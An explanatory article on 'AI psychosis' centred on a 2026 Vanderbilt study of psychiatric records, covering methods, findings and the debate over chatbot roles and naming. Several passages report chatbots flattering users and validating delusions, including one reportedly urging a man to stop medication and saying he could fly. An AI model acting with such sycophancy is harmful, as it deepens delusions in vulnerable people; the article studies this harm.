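# AI Psychosis and First-Episode Patients: The Vanderbilt Medical-Records Study of October 2026

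## Psychosis, first episodes and the worry about chatbots

AI psychosis is an informal name for psychosis in which a person's conversations with an AI chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, seem to have played some part. The term spread online, and experts interviewed for The Washington Post's *Disturbing rise of AI psychosis* (2025) said it is not a clinical diagnosis. On 7 October 2026, JAMA Psychiatry published the results of a search for such cases in patient records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), the researchers classed 28 of 215,712 mental health patients as having AI psychosis, and 61% of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode.

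### Psychosis and how it begins

Psychosis is a collection of symptoms that involve some loss of contact with reality, according to *Understanding Psychosis*, a public guide from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH). Schizophrenia is the best-known cause, but bipolar disorder, severe depression, dementia, certain prescription medicines, drug misuse and lack of sleep can also bring it on. Some people experience psychosis without ever meeting the criteria for a lasting disorder. NIMH estimates that between 15 and 100 people in every 100,000 develop psychosis each year.

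Clinicians sort the symptoms of psychosis into groups. *Identification of Psychosis Risk and Diagnosis of First-Episode Psychosis* (Lundin, Blouin and colleagues, 2024) describes "positive" symptoms, which add something to a person's experience, and "negative" ones, which take something away, such as motivation, facial expression or the wish for company. The positive symptoms are hallucinations (most often voices) and delusions. Disorganised speech and behaviour form another group.

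They define a delusion as a false belief that a person holds tenaciously despite contrary information and that does not fit the norms of the person's culture. The last condition excludes ordinary religious conviction. The DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, emphasizes fixity. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a review from June 2026, reproduces the manual's definition of delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change in light of conflicting evidence. The most common themes are persecution (hidden cameras are watching me) and reference (the television has a message for me). Grandiose delusions, in which people believe they have a special mission or gift, are also common.

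Psychotic symptoms develop gradually, and mild versions are common. Many healthy people have felt their phone buzz when it had not. Someone with more severe symptoms might hear indistinct whispering a few times a week, find it upsetting and start avoiding groups, but still suspect that the whispers are not real. When symptoms are most severe, the same person hears a clear voice every day commenting on what they do, and stops leaving the house. As symptoms worsen, people become less able to doubt that the experiences are real. Lundin and colleagues' working threshold for full psychosis is symptoms that take up an average of at least an hour a day, four days a week, for a month, or that are seriously disorganising or dangerous.

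Psychiatrists use two terms for the period before that threshold. "Prodrome" means the milder symptoms that often precede a first episode, and strictly a clinician can identify it only once the episode has come. "Clinical high risk" describes young people who have warning signs now and may or may not become psychotic. About 85% of them qualify because they have weakened forms of positive symptoms that recur at least weekly. Another 10% or so have had brief bursts of full symptoms that went away without treatment, and the remaining 5% combine an inherited or personality-based risk with a steep drop in functioning. Psychiatrists have been dropping "prodrome" for this group because most of its members never develop a psychotic disorder. *Age at onset of mental disorders worldwide* (Solmi, Radua and colleagues, 2021) gives the chance of developing one as 25% over three years.

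"First-episode psychosis" literally means a person's first full psychotic episode. In clinics and research papers, though, the term often covers anyone whose symptoms began within the past two to five years, so a first-episode patient may be in the first week of illness or may have been unwell for years. Lundin and colleagues think "recent-onset psychosis" would be more accurate.

Solmi and colleagues pooled population studies from around the world and found that psychotic disorders typically begin in young adulthood, most often at about 20 and a half. The median age of onset is higher, at 25, because some people fall ill much later. Half of all onsets occur between the ages of 20 and 34, and only about one in eight before 18.

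Psychosis usually develops slowly. *Can We Detect the Undetected?*, a study of electronic health records, compared first-episode patients whom a high-risk service had identified beforehand with those whom such services had missed. The psychosis prodrome lasted a median of 13 months in the first group and 12 in the second. The averages were over 18 months in both because some prodromes lasted years. Families tend to notice changes before anyone uses the word psychosis. NIMH's list of warning signs includes suspiciousness, broken sleep, falling grades and much more time spent alone. Even after psychotic symptoms appear, people commonly go more than a year without treatment. An account that begins with a few weeks of intense chatbot use may therefore miss the start of the illness.

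### From television to a machine that answers

People build delusions out of what is around them, and for a century much of that has been technology. Carlbring and Andersson (2025) point out in *AI psychosis is not a new threat* that people with psychosis have long worked books, films, music and new technologies into their beliefs. Some believed that radio and television were sending them hidden messages, and later delusions involved the internet and smartphones. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, a review from August 2026, draws on a group of patients studied by Burns and colleagues, some of whom felt that their phones or social media platforms were reading their thoughts or choosing posts to harass them.

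On this view, a delusion about ChatGPT could be the same kind of delusion that patients used to have about television, with a newer technology as its object. In *You're Not Crazy*, one of the first clinical case reports on the subject, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that some AI delusions may only reflect how common the technology has become, and that the press coverage may be partly a moral panic.

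The most important difference between chatbots and earlier technologies in the history of delusions is that chatbots reply. Someone who believes a newsreader is addressing him can talk back, but the broadcast won't change in response, so he has to supply any confirmation himself. If he types the same belief into a chatbot, he gets several fluent paragraphs about it. Pierre and colleagues, who had read their patient's chat logs, drew this contrast with radio and television and concluded that the chatbot had helped her delusions to form. The August 2026 review adds that software that replies in natural language encourages people to see an intention behind the words.

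A chatbot's answers depend on how developers build it. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous quantities of text to predict how a passage will continue. The model calculates how probable each possible next word (or fragment of a word) is given the conversation so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The user's own messages are part of that text, so a conversation full of secret signs makes further secret signs more likely. This method produces plausible replies but doesn't ensure that they are accurate. Developers then train the model again using people's ratings or comparisons of replies, which shifts it towards the kind people prefer. Dolan (2025) explains in *ChatGPT psychosis?* that this rewards answers that make users happy, and people are often happier with a reply that agrees with them or praises them, whether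 or not the user is right.

The result is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. It can arise because raters on balance like approval, even if the software has no wish to please. Its degree varies between models, and developers can train against it. In the spring of 2025, critics complained that an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, had made it much more sycophantic. A flattering chatbot is a nuisance for most people, but it is also less likely to contradict someone whose belief is becoming a delusion, and contradiction is one of the few things that might help.

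### A hypothesis and its first cases

Søren Dinesen Østergaard of Aarhus University in Denmark was the first psychiatrist to describe the danger in a journal, in an August 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. He had tried ChatGPT after its release in late 2022 and, as he recalls in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, had a "gut feeling" that it could be risky for people prone to delusions.

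In Dolan's account, Østergaard argued that using a chatbot feels like talking to someone, even though the user knows it is a machine. The strain of holding both ideas, known as cognitive dissonance, might feed a delusion in a person already disposed to one, especially if the chatbot goes along with far-fetched ideas. Østergaard had no verified cases and made up examples of what clinicians might see, such as a patient convinced that a foreign intelligence agency was spying through the chatbot and another who believed they had worked out with ChatGPT how to save the planet's climate. His claim concerned only people prone to psychosis and left open how chatbots might affect anyone else.

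Then, in 2025, newspapers and magazines began to print stories much like his inventions. Pierre and colleagues cite six from four outlets between 4 May and 8 August alone. Rolling Stone described people whose partners had come to regard ChatGPT as a divine mentor. The New York Times wrote about Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who had asked ChatGPT about the theory that reality is a simulation. He came to spend as much as 16 hours a day talking to it, and its replies encouraged him to stop his medication and told him he could fly if he believed it completely. Torres eventually pulled back. The Wall Street Journal reported on a 56-year-old man with a history of mental illness. ChatGPT had repeatedly confirmed his suspicions of the people around him, and the case ended in death. Canadian television reported more cases. Hudon and Stip's *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions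 or "AI Psychosis"* mentions one of them, a 47-year-old man who became certain that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory.

Østergaard returned to the subject in the summer of 2025 with an editorial, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions: From Guesswork to Emerging Cases*, which Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica accepted two days after receiving it. He reported that users, relatives and journalists had been writing to him about very long chats in which odd ideas hardened into conviction. Monthly views of the 2023 piece had risen from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June. Those views measure public attention, not how many people were ill, and the letters came from people who already suspected the chatbot. Østergaard seems to have been well aware of the problem. He told his university that he was "quite certain" of a causal link, but that his personal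 opinion was "quite uninteresting" until somebody tested it.

He proposed three ways of doing so. Clinicians should publish case reports, with their patients' consent, so that the field no longer had to rely on journalists for descriptions of symptoms. Researchers should interview people who had been through such episodes, and run experiments that record what happens to volunteers' thoughts, mood and brain activity as they talk to a chatbot.

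Case reports came first, and they appeared slowly. In late 2025, Pierre and colleagues, psychiatrists in San Francisco, published one about a 26-year-old woman with no earlier psychosis. The only precedent they knew of in the psychiatric literature was a patient who had become psychotic after taking sodium bromide at a chatbot's suggestion, which is a poisoning and so a different problem. As late as June 2026, in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin still presented their patient as one of the first in print whose exchanges with the chatbot were available to readers.

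Most experiments did not involve patients. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, from November 2025, tested whether ChatGPT could respond appropriately to invented messages with psychotic content. Yeung and colleagues scripted simulated users whose messages grew steadily more delusional and scored how several chatbots replied. They found that the chatbots reinforced the delusions to varying degrees, and did so more readily when the user only hinted at them. The literature was still small. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, from August 2026, covers seven articles on AI psychosis, of which six were conceptual and the seventh was Yeung's.

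Before 2026, evidence of how serious the problem was came mostly from press stories, single case reports and simulated chats. Hudon and Stip acknowledged in December 2025 that the prevalence was unknown. Press stories could not establish it, because reporters looked for people who had used chatbots. Pierre and colleagues also warn that a person who seemed well beforehand may have had an undetected mood disorder, a drug habit or several sleepless nights that only a careful clinical history would reveal. A case report includes that history, but for only one patient. Simulated chats show what a chatbot will write to a deluded user, but not how its replies affect a real person.

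Hospital records fill some of that gap. They cover everyone who came for care, including the many patients with psychosis who never mentioned a chatbot, so researchers can calculate how common the cases are among patients and compare them with the others. Clinicians at Vanderbilt had noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI, and they had more than three years of records to search.

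## How the Vanderbilt study was done and what it found

### Why clinicians searched the records

In January 2026, a Vanderbilt psychologist told The New York Times about seven patients in a single year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. Some had no history of mental illness. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that some patients had come to believe that a person they were attracted to was sending them secret spiritual messages, while others thought that dead relatives were communicating with them through digital signals.

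Seven cases are hard to interpret without knowing how many other patients talked to chatbots just as much and came to no harm. A clinician is also likely to remember a patient with a prophetic chatbot better than one who used a chatbot for homework. A forensic psychiatrist at UC Davis Health in Sacramento told the newspaper that she had evaluated about 30 people for violent felony charges the year before, and that in two of them chatbot use had intensified delusional thinking before the crimes. Her figure has a denominator, but people facing such charges are a small and unusual group, so it doesn't help much with patients in general.

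The Vanderbilt team reviewed medical records to find out how common AI-induced psychosis was and what might put a person at risk, Psychiatric News reports. They worked from existing clinical notes and did not question any patients. Zachary Bergson was the paper's first author, and Julia Sheffield, an associate professor of psychiatry and behavioral sciences, was a co-investigator.

### From 578,000 encounters to 73 patients

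An electronic health record contains coded entries, such as diagnoses and prescriptions, and notes that clinicians write in prose. AI psychosis has no code, so the researchers searched the notes for words connected with AI. In June 2026 they posted a preprint (a version of the paper released before peer review) titled *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*. Its abstract gives "ChatGPT" and "AI" as examples of the search words.

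The search covered records from 1 December 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 15 April 2026. In that time 215,712 people received mental health care at the centre, according to Psychiatric News. They had 578,058 encounters, the researchers' term for visits, admissions and other contacts, according to Lee (2026) in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, a post on a Korean blog. Лищук (Lishchuk, 2026), in *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые*, an article for the Russian science site N+1, gives the figure as more than 578,000. The average was 2.7 encounters per patient, so many patients had only a few occasions on which a clinician could have asked about a chatbot and recorded the answer.

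A keyword search finds many notes that have nothing to do with the question. In medical notes, "AI" can also stand for aortic insufficiency, a leaking heart valve, or for adrenal insufficiency, a shortage of certain hormones. A note might also mention artificial intelligence because the patient works in software. The team therefore discarded records that weren't really about AI. 刘 (2026), in *与AI互动或加重初发精神病患者症状*, an article from the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, describes the procedure as a keyword search followed by manual screening. (刘 is the surname Liu.)

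Manual screening removes false matches, but it can't recover patients the keyword search missed. Suppose a young man spends every night talking to a chatbot about a conspiracy against him. If nobody at the clinic asks about it, or if the psychiatrist writes only that he "spends a lot of time online", his notes contain none of the keywords and the search misses him.

The researchers also discarded records in which the primary diagnosis did not include psychosis. This left out patients whom chatbot use might have harmed in other ways, such as by deepening a depression. It probably also left out most people at clinical high risk, whose symptoms are still too mild for a diagnosis of psychosis. Sheffield told Psychiatric News that generative AI could worsen psychosis in high-risk people as well as in those at an early stage of the illness. That may well be right, but the evidence for the high-risk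 group has to come mainly from other sources.

According to Лищук, 187 encounters from 73 patients remained after these exclusions. That is roughly one encounter in 3,100 and one patient in 3,000.

### How the raters sorted the patients

Three raters read the notes and judged whether each patient's psychosis had anything to do with a chatbot. The team ended up with three groups of patients.

The AI psychosis group consists of 28 patients whose symptoms, in the raters' judgement, had got worse through chatbot use. Another 17 patients had used a chatbot with no evident effect on their symptoms, for instance to look up recipes, an example that Лищук mentions. The remaining patients, also 28, had delusions about AI, but their notes contained no evidence that they had used a chatbot. The 28 cases of AI psychosis make up 0.013% of the centre's mental health patients.

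The study is much more informative because the researchers included the other 45 patients for comparison. If AI psychosis were only the old television delusion with AI in place of the television, one might expect the 28 patients who had it to closely resemble the 28 with AI-themed delusions. The patients in the neutral-use group had psychosis and used chatbots, apparently without harm, so any differences between them and the AI psychosis group could help show who is vulnerable.

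Both comparisons depend on what clinicians wrote down. Some of the 28 patients with AI-themed delusions but no documented chatbot use may still have used a chatbot, perhaps heavily, and might belong in the AI psychosis group. If so, the real difference between the groups could be larger or smaller than the one found in the notes.

The notes are also a poor guide to how often chatbots do harm, because a psychiatrist has much more reason to record that a chatbot told a patient he was the messiah than that it gave him a recipe. The raters linked chatbot use to worse symptoms in 28 of the 45 patients with documented use, or 62%, but this doesn't show that chatbots make psychosis worse in most patients who use them.

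For the patients with AI psychosis, the raters also chose among four roles the chatbot might have played. An amplifier worsens existing symptoms, while a catalyst sets off new symptoms in a previously healthy person. A co-author develops a harmful story with the user over many exchanges. When the chatbot is the object, the delusion is about the chatbot itself. The researchers settled on these categories before the reading began, which stopped them from inventing categories to suit the cases but meant that a patient might fit none of them. Lee traces the scheme to a proposal that The Lancet Digital Health published earlier in 2026.

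The team also checked the records for patients whose chatbot use was part of their first psychotic episode.

### What they found

The table lists each result and the account it comes from. The role percentages are out of the 28 patients with AI psychosis.

| Result | AI psychosis group | Comparison | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a first psychotic episode | 17 of 28 (60.7%) | Neutral use 17.6%; AI-themed delusions 28.5% | Лищук; Lee for the count of 17 |
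| Median age | 27.5 | 32 among all 73 patients, who were 17 to 81 years old | Lee for 27.5; Лищук for the rest |
| Male | 67.9% | 65.8% of all 73 patients | Лищук |
| Diagnosis of unspecified psychosis | More common | Less common in the other groups | Лищук |
| Past psychiatric admissions, psychiatric prescriptions, suicide attempts | No significant difference | No significant difference | Лищук |
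| ChatGPT named | 53.6% | Not applicable | The preprint; Лищук |
| Chatbot as amplifier | 18 (64.3%) | Not applicable | Лищук for the count; the preprint for the percentage |
| Chatbot as object | 6 (21.4%) | Not applicable | Лищук |
| Chatbot as catalyst | 3 (10.7%) | Not applicable | Лищук |
| Chatbot as co-author | 1 (3.6%) or none | Not applicable | Лищук for 1; 刘 and Lee for none |

The clearest result is that the share of patients in a first episode was more than twice as high in the AI psychosis group as among patients with AI-themed delusions, and more than three times as high as among neutral users. Both differences were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce differences so large. However, the percentages imply small counts, with only three neutral users and eight patients with AI-themed delusions in a first episode.

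Patients with AI psychosis were also significantly younger than the others, and more of them had a diagnosis of unspecified psychosis. Clinicians use that label when a patient is clearly psychotic but doesn't fit a specific disorder, often because it is too early to tell. Schizophrenia, for example, requires signs of illness lasting at least six months. The findings on age, diagnosis and first episodes are probably related, because people who have just become psychotic tend to be young and their doctors haven't had time to settle on a diagnosis. The median age of 27.5 is close to 25, the median age at which psychotic disorders begin in the population studies that Solmi and colleagues pooled.

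Sex made little difference. About two-thirds of the 28 patients in the AI psychosis group were men, but so were about two-thirds of everyone else in the sample, so the group's male majority doesn't suggest that men are at higher risk.

More surprisingly, the groups did not differ significantly in past psychiatric admissions, although people in a first episode would normally have spent less time in hospital than people who have been ill for years. Perhaps some had earlier admissions for depression or another problem, or perhaps the count included admissions for the current episode. It is also quite possible that the groups did differ and the study was too small to detect it. If 14 of the 28 patients in one group had been in hospital before and only 8 of the 28 in the other, the difference would still not be significant on a standard test. For the same reason, the results don't show that the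 groups were alike in prescriptions or suicide attempts.

According to Лищук, 53.6% of patients with AI psychosis used ChatGPT, but the preprint's abstract gives 53.6% as the share of patients for whom "ChatGPT" was the keyword that matched. The true share of ChatGPT users could be higher, because a nurse's note that a patient "has been talking to an AI" could refer to ChatGPT or one of its competitors. The figure can't show that ChatGPT is more dangerous than other chatbots, since it was also the best-known and most widely used. By Psychiatric News' count, 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024.

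### The roles, and a disagreement over one patient

In nearly two-thirds of the cases, the raters thought the chatbot had worsened symptoms the patient already had. They identified only three patients, about one in nine of the AI psychosis group, in whom it seemed to have set off psychosis in a previously healthy person. These cases come closest to the popular idea of a chatbot driving a sane person mad.

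The published accounts differ on the last of the 28 patients. Лищук counts one case in which the chatbot was a co-author. 刘 reports no such cases and one patient who fitted none of the four roles, as does Lee, who relies on a Korean health news site for these numbers. The second version seems more likely to be correct because a journalist would be unlikely to add an unclassified patient by mistake. The N+1 article also contains two misprints in the same sentence. It gives the share of amplifiers as 63.4% and the share of co-authors as 4.6%, but 18 of 28 is 64.3% and 1 of 28 is 3.6%.

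One patient more or less doesn't affect the main results, but it is interesting that the co-author role was so rare or absent. Many press stories in 2025 described this kind of case, in which a person and a chatbot built an elaborate fantasy over weeks. Such cases may be uncommon among psychiatric patients, or the raters may have missed some because they worked from clinical notes, which are usually short summaries. Telling whether a chatbot helped invent a delusion or only agreed with it requires knowing who came up with each idea, and a psychiatrist with 20 minutes to write up an admission is unlikely to record that. Some of the 18 amplifiers might look more like co-authors to someone who had read the chats.

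### The preprint and the published version

The search ended on 1 April 2026 according to the preprint, but two weeks later according to Psychiatric News' report on the journal article. Both give the same sample of 73 patients: 28 with AI psychosis, 17 neutral users and 28 with AI-themed delusions. The team may have extended the search without finding anyone new, which would not be surprising because 73 patients in 40 months is fewer than two a month. Alternatively, the preprint and the journal article may state the date differently.

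The main percentages did not change either, but the title did. The preprint's full title referred to "evidence of the new clinical phenomenon" and of the vulnerability of people in the early phases of psychosis. The journal article's title, *Characterizing artificial intelligence psychosis in a large medical setting*, is more modest and leaves open whether the phenomenon is new.

### Limits that the researchers reported

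One of the two limitations listed by Psychiatric News is that all the patients came from a single medical center. Patients elsewhere may differ in age, in how ill they are when they arrive and in how much they use chatbots, and clinicians elsewhere may keep different notes. Vanderbilt's clinicians had already noticed patients with delusions about AI, so they may have asked about chatbots more often than clinicians at other hospitals and written down more of the answers. If so, the same search at another hospital would probably find fewer cases, even if just as many patients had been affected.

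The other limitation is that nobody has clinically validated the rating system. Validating it would mean checking that different raters reach the same verdict on the same patient and that their verdicts agree with an independent standard, such as a long interview or the chat logs. Without those checks, it's hard to know how many of the 28 patients another team would have put in the AI psychosis group. The raters also relied on a clinician's description of what had happened, and the clinician may have got it from a worried parent who was already convinced that the chatbot was to blame.

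The groups are so small that classifying a few patients differently could change the results considerably. If a second team of raters had moved three first-episode patients from the AI psychosis group to the neutral-use group, the share of first episodes would have been 56% among patients with AI psychosis and 30% among neutral users, and the gap would have shrunk from 43 percentage points to 26.

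## What counts as AI psychosis

Psychiatric News says the study defined AI psychosis as psychosis "linked with AI chatbot use". Raters recorded a link when they judged from clinical notes that a chatbot had worsened, triggered or shaped a patient's symptoms. Yet the same article opens by calling the condition "AI-induced psychosis". This is a stronger claim, because it suggests that the patient would have stayed well without the chatbot. If a man has believed for weeks that his neighbours are poisoning him and a chatbot then agrees, his psychosis is linked with the chatbot even though he was already ill.

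### What falls outside the definition

A person can have a delusion about AI without using a chatbot. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, the August 2026 review, distinguishes three kinds of AI that patients build delusions around: the algorithms that choose what people see online, chatbots, and programs that generate text, images or sound. The algorithms lend themselves to persecutory beliefs because a feed that closely matches someone's interests can feel like surveillance. A woman who is certain that someone picks the videos on her phone to torment her has an AI-themed delusion. If her notes mentioned no chatbot, she would belong in the Vanderbilt study's first comparison group.

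Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, said on a podcast covered by Pharmaceutical Technology that people used to have delusions about technology and now have them "with technology". Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, offer this as a working hypothesis and leave open whether the mechanism is new or an old one made stronger. A delusion can also be both about and with technology, as when someone spends months discussing with a chatbot the idea that the chatbot is a god.

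Whether use is neutral or counts as AI psychosis depends on its effect on symptoms, not the amount of use. Use is neutral if a patient with schizophrenia chats for five hours a day and gets no worse, but not if a few short conversations deepen the patient's paranoia.

Intense attachment to a chatbot is also distinct from psychosis. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) review interviews with adolescents and young adults who could not cut down, lost sleep, withdrew from other people and felt something like withdrawal symptoms when they stopped. They compare this with behavioural addictions such as gaming disorder, which the World Health Organization recognises, and discuss psychosis separately. A girl who says she loves her chatbot companion, and knows it is a program, has no delusion. She would have one if she became certain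 that the program was a conscious being who had chosen her, and no evidence could change her mind. A clinician may need some time to find out which she believes.

Some states between attachment and psychosis are harder to classify. In *Playing with the dials of belief*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) describe users who become gradually more preoccupied with ideas they rehearse with a chatbot, often with a feeling of revelation. They think this is much more common than outright delusion and not necessarily unhealthy. Some of these users have formed online communities and insist that they are not ill. In other cases, compulsive use does more harm than any belief. Elated users work with the chatbot on a project that seems hugely important to them and neglect food, sleep and family, but may say nothing clearly delusional. These episodes resemble mania. The Vanderbilt team would have excluded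 even a severely ill patient of this kind unless the primary diagnosis included psychosis.

### Four roles for a chatbot

The four roles that the raters used come from *Beyond artificial intelligence psychosis*, a 2026 paper in The Lancet Digital Health by Matthew Flathers, a software engineer; Spencer Roux, who has lived with schizophrenia; and John Torous, a psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis. Their abstract opens with four real cases that had all been called AI psychosis. They argue that the cases are different phenomena that need different treatment and safeguards, and they propose sorting them by what the chatbot did.

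One of their four cases seems to fit the catalyst role, in which the person was healthy beforehand. A father asked a chatbot about pi, spent more than 300 hours with it, and came to believe in mathematical formulas that could alter reality. He appears to be the 47-year-old from the Canadian television reports. Augustin and colleagues describe a man of that age, with the same number of hours, as having had no previous mental illness. In an interview for Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?*, Torous called the catalyst role the "classic or truest form of AI psychosis". His example is a person who was not likely to develop the illness, began to use a chatbot and then showed signs of it. But clinicians cannot look up how likely a patient was to fall ill without using a chatbot.

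As an example of the amplifier role, Flathers and colleagues mention an Australian woman in the early stages of psychosis whose symptoms worsened when a chatbot validated her distorted beliefs. Torous instead imagines a patient who is managing an established mental illness well until he starts a make-believe romance with a chatbot that keeps him up all night. The patient sleeps less and sees fewer people, and his illness gets worse. Lost sleep and isolation can cause this even if the chatbot never agrees with a delusion.

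Torous illustrates the co-author role with the case of a British teenager who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. According to court records, a chatbot companion had reinforced his claim to be an assassin and encouraged him as he turned the idea into a plan. In the interview, Torous ties this role to risky action, but the abstract's broader wording covers any part in developing a harmful narrative, whether or not the person acts on it.

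Torous illustrates the object role with a hypothetical person who is developing schizophrenia, has become very suspicious, and starts to say that the chatbot has supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the schizophrenia. The remaining case in the abstract, a Florida man whose grief at losing his ChatGPT persona ended in a fatal encounter with police, probably belongs here too, although grief over a chatbot is not by itself a delusion.

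Torous would like clinicians to ask whether the AI was the catalyst instead of whether a case is AI psychosis. The answer may matter because Augustin and colleagues suspect that the psychology differs between people already prone to psychosis and people who were previously healthy. In the first group, a chatbot may act on known weaknesses such as jumping to conclusions, while the second may be drawn in more as recruits are drawn into a cult or a conspiracy theory. If so, the two groups may need different help.

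### Where the roles run together

The typology's categories describe different aspects of a case, so one patient can easily fit three of them. "Catalyst" and "amplifier" differ in whether the symptoms were there before the chatbot. "Object" describes what the delusion is about, and "co-author" describes how it grew. Torous's patient with the all-night romance is an amplifier case. If he came to believe that the chatbot truly loved him, it would also be the object of his delusion, and if he and the chatbot had built up the love story over several weeks, it would be a co-author as well.

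The Vanderbilt raters seem to have allowed one role per patient, since the counts (18 amplifiers, six objects, three catalysts and one patient whose role is in dispute) add up to 28. The chatbot may therefore also have worsened the symptoms of a patient in the object group, and the totals would not show it.

The results depend most on which patients the amplifier role covers. In the interview, Torous restricts the role to patients with "a documented history of psychosis or delusions". In the abstract he wrote with Flathers and Roux, the requirement is only "pre-existing psychiatric symptoms", and the Australian woman they describe was at an early stage. When Nagata and colleagues restate the typology, they apply the role to prodromal symptoms. Augustin and colleagues broaden it further to include a pre-existing vulnerability to psychosis, which a person can have without any symptoms.

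A 20-year-old student might hear faint whispers for two months before he first uses ChatGPT, and be in hospital with full psychosis by the spring. Under the rule given in the interview, the chatbot was not an amplifier, because he has no documented history. It was hardly a catalyst either, because the whispers came first. Under the published definition, however, it was an amplifier.

The Vanderbilt team must have used the wider rule, as a little arithmetic confirms. Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 were in a first episode and 18 had the amplifier rating. Ten patients did not have that rating. Even if all ten were in a first episode, seven more first-episode patients would be left over, and those seven must be among the amplifiers:

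17 + 18 − 28 = 7

At least seven of the 18 amplifier patients were in a first episode, and the true number is probably higher. The three catalyst patients were presumably all in a first episode, since that role is for previously healthy people. If the other 14 first-episode patients were spread evenly among the remaining 25 patients, about ten of the amplifier patients would have been in a first episode.

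People in a first episode normally have no documented history of psychosis. Torous's spoken rule would therefore disqualify at least seven of the 18 amplifiers, leaving at most 11 and reducing their share of the group from 64% to at most 39%. The finding that chatbots mostly worsened existing symptoms depends on counting symptoms that no clinician had recorded before the episode.

The wider rule still seems better, because psychosis usually builds up slowly and it would be odd to ignore a patient's earlier symptoms just because nobody had written them down. But it makes the raters' job harder, because they have to decide from the notes of a first admission whether the suspicion or the whispers began before the chatbot use. The patient, the family and the admitting doctor may all be unsure. A rater who assumes there must have been earlier symptoms will hardly ever find a catalyst.

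The case of a 26-year-old woman whom Pierre and colleagues treated shows how much a chatbot's role depends on the patient's history. She had no earlier psychosis, so the chatbot could have been a catalyst in her first episode. She later relapsed, after she had stopped her antipsychotic medicine and gone back to the chatbot. Because she now had a documented history of psychosis, the chatbot would count as an amplifier under any rule.

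The object role has a different problem because it closely resembles the AI-themed delusions that the study used for comparison. Лищук describes the AI psychosis group as patients who got worse through chatbot use. In Torous's example of developing schizophrenia, however, the chatbot may not have made anything worse, and the patient may have become suspicious of it only because it was at hand. The raters may have seen signs of worsening in all six patients with the object rating. If they saw none, the only difference between these patients and the comparison group was that someone had noted their chatbot use, and a stricter count of AI psychosis would be 22.

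The co-author role makes the study hard to compare with other work. Augustin and colleagues reserve their term "AI-associated delusions" for false beliefs that a person and a chatbot actively construct together over sustained use. By that definition, the chatbot is a co-author in every true case, yet the Vanderbilt raters found at most one case in which it played that role. The two positions don't contradict each other, because clinical notes are a poor source of evidence about joint construction. But the figure of 28 is not a count of AI-associated delusions in this narrower sense, and the group might include many or hardly any.

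### The dispute over the name

According to Лищук, Hudon and Stip proposed "AI psychosis" as a descriptive term. Their article appeared in December 2025, but the term was already in use by September, when O'Toole (2025) noted in *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, that it had recently emerged. O'Toole quoted a WIRED article by Robert Hart, "AI Psychosis Is Rarely Psychosis at All", in which James MacCabe of King's College London called "psychosis" a misnomer and suggested "AI delusional disorder". Delusional disorder is an existing diagnosis for people who have had delusions for at least a month without other prominent psychotic symptoms.

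MacCabe was also one of Morrin's co-authors on the best-known review of the subject, published in The Lancet Psychiatry in 2026. It is a "Personal View", an article in which experts set out their own position, and it draws together 20 cases from the media. According to a summary by Augustin and colleagues, who include Morrin, the recurring themes were spiritual awakening, the belief that the AI was sentient, and romantic attachment. The cases tended to progress from first use through a slow drift in beliefs to a change in behaviour. In the preprint, *Delusions by design?*, Morrin's team had written of "so-called" AI psychosis. They prefer the term "AI-associated delusions".

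The first of their two reasons concerns symptoms. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* reports that the people in Morrin's cases had clear delusions but none of the hallucinations or disordered thoughts that would point to a more chronic psychotic disorder. In *Playing with the dials of belief*, Morrin and colleagues say more cautiously that hallucinations and disordered thoughts have been uncommon.

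This evidence is weaker than it looks because the cases came from journalists, and most reported cases lack a structured psychiatric assessment, as Augustin and colleagues acknowledge. A reporter will mention that a man thinks he is a prophet, but may never ask whether he hears voices, and is unlikely to notice that his face has become less expressive. The objection also applies less to the Vanderbilt study, because the team kept only patients whose primary diagnosis included psychosis. The word "psychosis" is accurate for those 28 people, whether or not it is accurate for the people in the press reports.

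Morrin's second reason is that "associated" claims less about cause. In "AI psychosis", as in "cannabis psychosis", the first word names the supposed cause. Augustin and colleagues state that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. Morrin and colleagues think that in most cases the chatbot helped to bring on or prolong the problem, or was just part of its setting. In a July 2026 conference abstract reviewing about 15 cases, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues likewise conclude that the evidence points to chatbots reinforcing delusions, not producing schizophrenia from nothing.

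The alternative name, "AI-associated delusions", also has faults. Morrin and colleagues define these as beliefs that the person and the chatbot construct together, which is a much stronger claim about the chatbot's contribution than "associated" implies. A clinician who didn't know the definition might apply the term to the woman with the tormenting video feed, whom Morrin and colleagues mean to exclude. The term also leaves out patients whose main symptom is disorganised speech, and the manic-looking cases without clear delusions.

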